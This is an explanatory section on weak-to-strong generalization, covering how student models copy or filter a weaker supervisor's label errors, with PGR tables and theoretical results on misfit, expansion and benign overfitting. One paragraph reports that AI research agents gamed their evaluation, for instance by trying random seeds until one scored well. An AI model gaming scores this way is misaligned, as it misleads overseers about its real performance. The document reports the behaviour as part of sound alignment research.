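Goel and colleagues worry that such gains may shrink. Among 130 language models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, supervisors will have less to teach their students, and more of the supervisors' mistakes will be ones the students would make anyway.

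### Newer measurements

Later studies mostly report PGR without separating agreement on right and wrong answers, so they give only indirect evidence about copying. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* also tested its two-stage method, which filters the questions and later puts some back, on math problems. The supervisors were ready-made chat models that answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept the questions on which one answer came up often. These are the resulting PGRs:

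| Supervisor → student | Test | Plain training | After filtering | After putting questions back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Deepseek 7B → 67B | GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Deepseek 7B → 67B | MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

The large gains from filtering suggest that wrong labels hurt the students' performance, either because the students copied them or because the labels interfered with learning. A PGR above 1 means that the student beat the model trained on gold labels, so that model was not an upper limit. PGR is also imprecise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the published accuracies imply a gap of only about 5.6 points, so one point of student accuracy changes PGR by about 0.18.

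Strict filtering of doubtful labels leaves the student fewer errors to copy, but it also removes hard questions that the student needs. On MATH, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, and past a certain threshold the student's accuracy began to drop.

Wen and colleagues found that PGR was still only about 0.2 for most existing methods in 2026, with Qwen3-4B as the student. On chat preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23, similar to the original reward-modeling results. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97.

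One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats copying as a statistical problem. Without using gold labels, it estimates how the supervisor's error rates vary with features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's untrained model agrees with it. It then combines each weak label with the student's judgment, giving that judgment more weight where the label is unreliable. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the data in which the weak labels best fit the student's features and the labels of similar items. EleutherAI's filters used much the same signals to drop a tenth of the data and did worse than no filtering, so details such as how much data to keep and how to balance the classes may matter a great deal.

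These scores are probably optimistic, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues also caught them exploiting the setup, for example by trying random seeds until one scored well. The researchers tried two of the methods on other tasks. One worked on both math and code, and the other failed on code, where the student's own predictions were much weaker.

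Wen and colleagues tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, and it improved accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, since they asked only for a one-word choice between two replies and did not let the model reason first.

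## Which errors a student can filter out in theory

Experiments show how many of the supervisor's errors a student copies, but they rarely explain why it copies some and not others. Mathematical work gives exact answers for simple students, most of which keep their pretrained features fixed and learn only how to weight them. Language models usually change their features during fine-tuning, so each result applies to them only as far as its assumptions hold.

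Most of these results use squared error, the average squared difference between a model's score and the true score.

### The part of an error that a student keeps

Suppose a supervisor grades long essays one point too high and short ones one point too low. It also grades essays with a title two points too high and essays without one two points too low. Half of the essays are long, and half of each length have a title. The errors are then +3, +1, −1 and −3 points, equally often, and the mean squared error is 5.

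The student learns a weighted sum of its features that fits these grades as closely as possible. We assume that it has unlimited data and can represent the true grade exactly. If its features encode length but nothing related to titles, it learns the true grade plus the length error. The title error averages out because the student's features don't distinguish essays with titles from essays without them, so the student's squared error is 1. If its features encode titles but not length, it keeps the title error, and its squared error is 4.

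Each possible set of grades can be pictured as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their grades. The grades the student can learn form a flat surface, which contains the true grades but not the supervisor's. Training moves the student to the point on this surface closest to the supervisor, so the supervisor, the student and the truth form a right triangle. By the Pythagorean theorem, the supervisor's error of 5 splits into 1 + 4. The student keeps the part along the surface and drops the part perpendicular to it.

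A student can copy part of an error even if it doesn't encode the cause. Suppose 75% of the long essays and 25% of the short ones have titles. The supervisor's squared error rises to 7. A student that encodes only length can partly predict which essays have a title, so it copies 4 of the 7 and filters out the other 3. Removing one suspicious cue from a student's input may therefore not remove the error if other features correlate with that cue.

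Li and Cai also cover students that cannot represent the truth exactly and would make some errors even with unlimited gold labels. This unavoidable error adds to the part that the student keeps. If the unavoidable error is 2, the two students in the first essay example have errors of 3 and 6, so the second is worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai's example has the same figures.

### Misfit and the student's gain

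The dropped part is the misfit, which here is the squared error between the student's scores and the weak labels after training. In the first essay example, the misfit is 4 for one student and 1 for the other, and each student improves on its supervisor by exactly that amount.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version, in which the student's gain is at least its misfit. The theorem allows any kind of supervisor error but makes four assumptions about the task and the student:

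- The task is to predict a number, and squared error measures success.
- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition.
- The true function is in the set.
- The student finds the function in the set that best fits the weak labels over all possible inputs.

The proof uses the same triangle. The student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor. If the angle at the student were smaller than 90 degrees, moving the student slightly toward the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor. Every point on that path is in the set, so the student would not be the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the supervisor's squared error is at least the sum of the student's squared error and the misfit.

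A second theorem allows for a limited number of weak labels and a student that can only approximate the truth. Both limits add error terms to the bound. Halving the term for limited data takes 16 times as many labels.

In experiments with frozen pretrained models and a trainable final layer, the gain was close to the misfit. One text task was grading essays by English learners, with BERT as the student and miniature BERTs as supervisors. The other was scoring French reviews of public services. Charikar and colleagues also found the same relationship on synthetic data with nonlinear final layers, which violate the convexity assumption.

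One proposed way to choose among several trained students is to subtract each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and pick the student with the lowest result. This method picked the best student on two of three datasets of molecules, but it requires gold labels to measure the supervisor's error. A squared error can't be negative, yet on one dataset the difference was negative for half of the supervisors, so the extra terms in the second theorem can be large.

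Misfit is not evidence of a gain if the student cannot represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the one with better features supervised the other, the student lost about as much accuracy as its misfit.

### Class, cue and length errors in yes/no tasks

Charikar and colleagues point out that in their regression setting any misfit moves the student toward the truth, while in classification the type of error may matter. For example, take the earlier case of 10,000 items with 3,000 wrong labels. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the supervisor's squared error equals its error rate, 0.30. The student scores each item by the share of "yes" labels among the items that look the same to the student, and answers "yes" if the score is above 0.5.

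| Where the 3,000 errors fall | Misfit | Student's squared error | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.21 | 0.09 | 100% |
| All in the "yes" class | 0.12 | 0.18 | 50% |
| On the longest items, student cannot combine length with the true answer | 0.21 | 0.09 | 100% |
| On the longest items, student can combine them | 0 | 0.30 | 70% |

In every row, the misfit and the student's squared error add up to 0.30, as the theorem requires. But in the second row, the student is less accurate than its 70% accurate supervisor even though its squared error is lower. It gives true "yes" items a score of 0.4. This has a lower squared error than the supervisor's labels, which are 0 for 60% of these items, but it is below the cutoff for "yes". The student therefore disagrees with its supervisor only on the 2,000 items the supervisor labeled "yes", and all of those labels were right.

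A student that can represent the true answer can also represent "the true answer, but with lower scores for one class". It will therefore keep this kind of class-dependent error, whatever other features it has and however capable it is.

As with long items, a student copies errors tied to a surface cue only if it can combine the cue with the true answer. In the earlier example of 10,000 sentence pairs, the supervisor accepted all 400 pairs whose words matched but whose meaning was reversed. A student that can only add a fixed amount to its score for matching words gives these pairs a score of about 0.39 and correctly rejects them, because raising the score enough to accept them would worsen its fit on the other pairs. A student with a separate feature for "words match and meaning differs" gives them a score of 1 and copies every error.

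A language model can learn such combined features during fine-tuning. With enough weak labels, it should behave like the more flexible student and copy errors on reversed sentences or long inputs, but with few labels or short training, it may behave like the simpler one. This fits the training curves of Burns and colleagues, whose students began to learn errors on the longest prompts well before training ended.

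### When correct neighbors outvote wrong labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan analyze classification directly, without assuming a linear student. Their theorem has two main conditions. The student must give most items the same answer it gives most of their neighbors, such as paraphrases, and the data must have enough expansion, measured by a number c. Roughly, if a large group contains some share of a class's correctly labeled items, its neighbors must include at least c times that share of the class's wrongly labeled items.

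Let α be the share of wrong labels in a class. In the simplest case, where the student always gives neighbors the same answer, its error in that class is at most

(share of weak labels it disagrees with) + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 20% of them. If c is 0.8, the limit is 0.20 + 0.30 × (−0.2) = 0.14, less than half the supervisor's error. If c is 0.3, the limit is 0.365, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

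The two-word sentiment rule is a small test of the theory. A tighter version of the formula gave limits of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, each within two points of the student's worst error rate. The theory correctly separated the class in which the student corrected the rule from the one in which it did not. However, measuring c exactly takes too much computation because it requires finding the group with the fewest useful neighbors. Lang and colleagues used an approximate search that can miss that group, so the true c may be lower and the limits too optimistic.

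Different error patterns break different conditions:

- Errors concentrated on one class break the theorem if at least half of the labels in that class are wrong. A milder lean is allowed, but the class with more errors gets a weaker guarantee.
- Errors on long items break the condition on expansion. A paraphrase of a long passage is usually also long, so if the supervisor mislabels nearly all long items, their neighbors are mislabeled too and c is close to zero.
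- Errors that follow a word cue may satisfy the condition on expansion, because rewording often removes the cue. They can instead break the condition that the student treats neighbors alike.

For example, given the premise "The nurse was thanked by the pilot", a supervisor that relies on word overlap wrongly accepts "The nurse thanked the pilot", but may correctly reject "The nurse expressed gratitude to the pilot", which shares fewer words with the premise. A student that treats the two hypotheses as equivalent cannot fit both labels. But Rizwan and colleagues found that word overlap still affects the internal features of current language models, so a student may treat the hypotheses differently and fit both labels.

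Researchers could test this condition on a fine-tuned language model without gold labels by asking it to label paraphrases of the same item and counting how often its answer changes. The theorem would guarantee little for a student that often changes its answer, even if its supervisor's errors were well scattered. Lang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on fixed sentence embeddings, and fine-tuning could make a model more or less consistent.

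Their theory also covers items without weak labels. The two-word rule left many reviews unlabeled, and the student's worst error rates on these were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing. When a method discards doubtful weak labels, a student can still learn about the discarded items from their neighbors, if enough of those neighbors remain.

### Learning from labels that are almost random

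In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) proved that a student can do well even when its supervisor is hardly better than chance. Their proof covers a yes/no task in which both models are linear classifiers. The student has all of the supervisor's features, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly. Both models have more features than training labels and fit every label exactly.

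In one theoretical model, the true answer depends on a single direction in feature space, which the student's pretrained features emphasize more than the supervisor's do. The supervisor trains on a few gold labels and learns a rule that depends slightly on the true direction and also on many irrelevant ones. Its accuracy is close to 50%, but the true direction influences all of its labels. When the student trains on many of these labels, the effect of the true direction accumulates, while each irrelevant direction stays weak.

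The student's accuracy depends on λ, the ratio of true signal to everything else in its score:

accuracy = 0.5 + arctan(λ)/π

Accuracy is 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when λ is 1 and 97% when λ is 10. As the datasets and models grow, λ goes to zero or infinity, depending on whether the number of weak labels is above a threshold, so accuracy approaches 50% or 100%. In some settings, the student would fail if it trained on the supervisor's small set of gold labels but succeeds when it trains on the larger set of nearly random weak labels.

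At realistic sizes the change is gradual. In simulations where the supervisor trained on 50 gold labels, its accuracy was close to chance, and the student's accuracy rose with the number of weak labels. But Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to stop benefiting from more labels and start imitating the supervisor once it has many more weak labels than features.

The supervisor's errors in this model are very different from a real small model's:

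- They cannot lean toward one class. The inputs are symmetric around zero and the classifiers have no constant term, so the error rates for "yes" and "no" items are equal.
- They do not follow one strong cue. Most of the supervisor's error is spread over directions that the student's features do not emphasize.
- They cannot reverse the true answer on long items, unless the combination of length and true answer is itself one of the features.

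If the second condition fails, so that the supervisor's rule relies heavily on a direction to which the student's features give intermediate emphasis, Wu and Sahai expect a student with enough weak labels to imitate that rule. They have not proved this extension. Word overlap seems a plausible example of such a direction, since language models represent it without relying on it alone.

The theory applies to a fine-tuned language model if fine-tuning barely changes its weights, because the model then behaves approximately like a linear classifier with fixed features. In that case, a very inaccurate supervisor can be useful if its errors are scattered and weak labels are plentiful. A supervisor that is 60% accurate because it follows a misleading cue could be much less useful than one that is 55% accurate because it learned only a little about the task.

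### Choosing between supervisors

If a supervisor has a squared error of 5 and the student can represent the truth, the student's error can be anything from 0 to 5, depending on how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent. When there are several supervisors, Li and Cai prove that knowing how their errors overlap does not help. The overlap shows which supervisors make the same mistakes but not which mistakes the student will keep.

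In Li and Cai's simulations, a supervisor's accuracy was a poor guide to how good its student would be. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors were spread equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. They used artificial supervisors and don't establish how large the mismatch is for real ones.

Unlabeled data cannot always reveal which supervisor is better. Li and Cai show this with three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with the same probability. Supervisor 1 gives an input the score 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives it −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first and −2u + z from the second. The true score is either 0.5u + v or exactly the opposite:

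| True score | Supervisor | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5u + v | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.5u + v | 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −0.5u − v | 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −0.5u − v | 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

A researcher without gold labels cannot tell which supervisor is better, because the inputs, weak labels and students are the same in both cases but the better supervisor is different. Misfit does not help either, because it is 1 in all four rows while the student's gain is either −1 or 3. They differ because the true score depends on v, which the student cannot represent, and this violates the third assumption of Charikar and colleagues.

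However, little information is missing. With k supervisors, a researcher needs at most k − 1 numbers to choose the best mix, so one number is enough here. Gold labels can provide it, and the number of labels needed does not depend on how many features the student has. In the example, if the true score is 0.5u + v, a student trained on 5/8 of supervisor 1's score plus 3/8 of supervisor 2's has an error of 2, lower than with either supervisor alone. For the opposite true score, the best weights are reversed.

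Without gold labels, a researcher can still detect a supervisor's lean toward one class by counting its "yes" labels on balanced data, and can prefer a supervisor that doesn't lean. The same check works for errors that follow a cue or occur on long inputs only if the researcher knows how often the true answer is "yes" among those inputs.

Li and Cai's exact formulas do not cover ordinary fine-tuning. They assume that training is linear, meaning that a student trained on the average of two sets of labels predicts the average of what students trained on each set would predict. This fails when the model's features change during training, or when the stopping point depends on the weak labels, as is standard in weak-to-strong experiments. But whether or not training is linear, it is hard to identify the correct answers without gold labels. A language model's answers after training depend on its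 pretraining and the weak labels, and neither shows which answers are correct unless the researcher makes some assumption about the task.

### Students that are not linear

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a student that learns a nonlinear function of one direction in its input. Pretraining gives the student a starting direction near the true one. Training on weak labels then pulls it toward the true direction with a strength of μ times its remaining distance, while the supervisor's errors can push it away with a strength of up to φ. The student is therefore guaranteed to keep improving only while its distance is above φ/μ. For example, if φ is 0.05 and μ is 0.5, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.1.

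Only the part of the supervisor's errors that remains after averaging over the data counts toward φ. Errors that push the student in conflicting directions largely cancel, while errors that follow a cue push it in a consistent direction. The theory predicts early improvement and then a plateau, which comes sooner when the errors follow a pattern. In this model, the student can represent the supervisor exactly, and the supervisor's own direction fits the weak labels perfectly, so the guarantee does not rule out a later drift toward the supervisor, like the decline Burns and colleagues saw in reward modeling.

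Without pretraining, the student in this model fails even with gold labels, because its starting direction is almost unrelated to the true one. Yao and colleagues tested the role of pretraining on hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Early checkpoints did not surpass their supervisors, but later ones did, after a fairly abrupt change. Success also correlated with how well the model represented concepts as directions in its features, which makes a language model more like the linear students in the other theories.

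Pretraining probably also gives a model better features for surface cues, length and the habits of smaller models. The results on Pythia and OLMo show when students start to beat their supervisors but not which errors they stop copying. Researchers could use the same snapshots to measure how often each student agrees with its supervisor's errors, separately for word-cue errors and errors on long inputs. If features for the truth develop faster than features for the cue, students from later snapshots should copy fewer errors. If both develop together, those students could be more accurate overall and still copy the errors that follow the cue.
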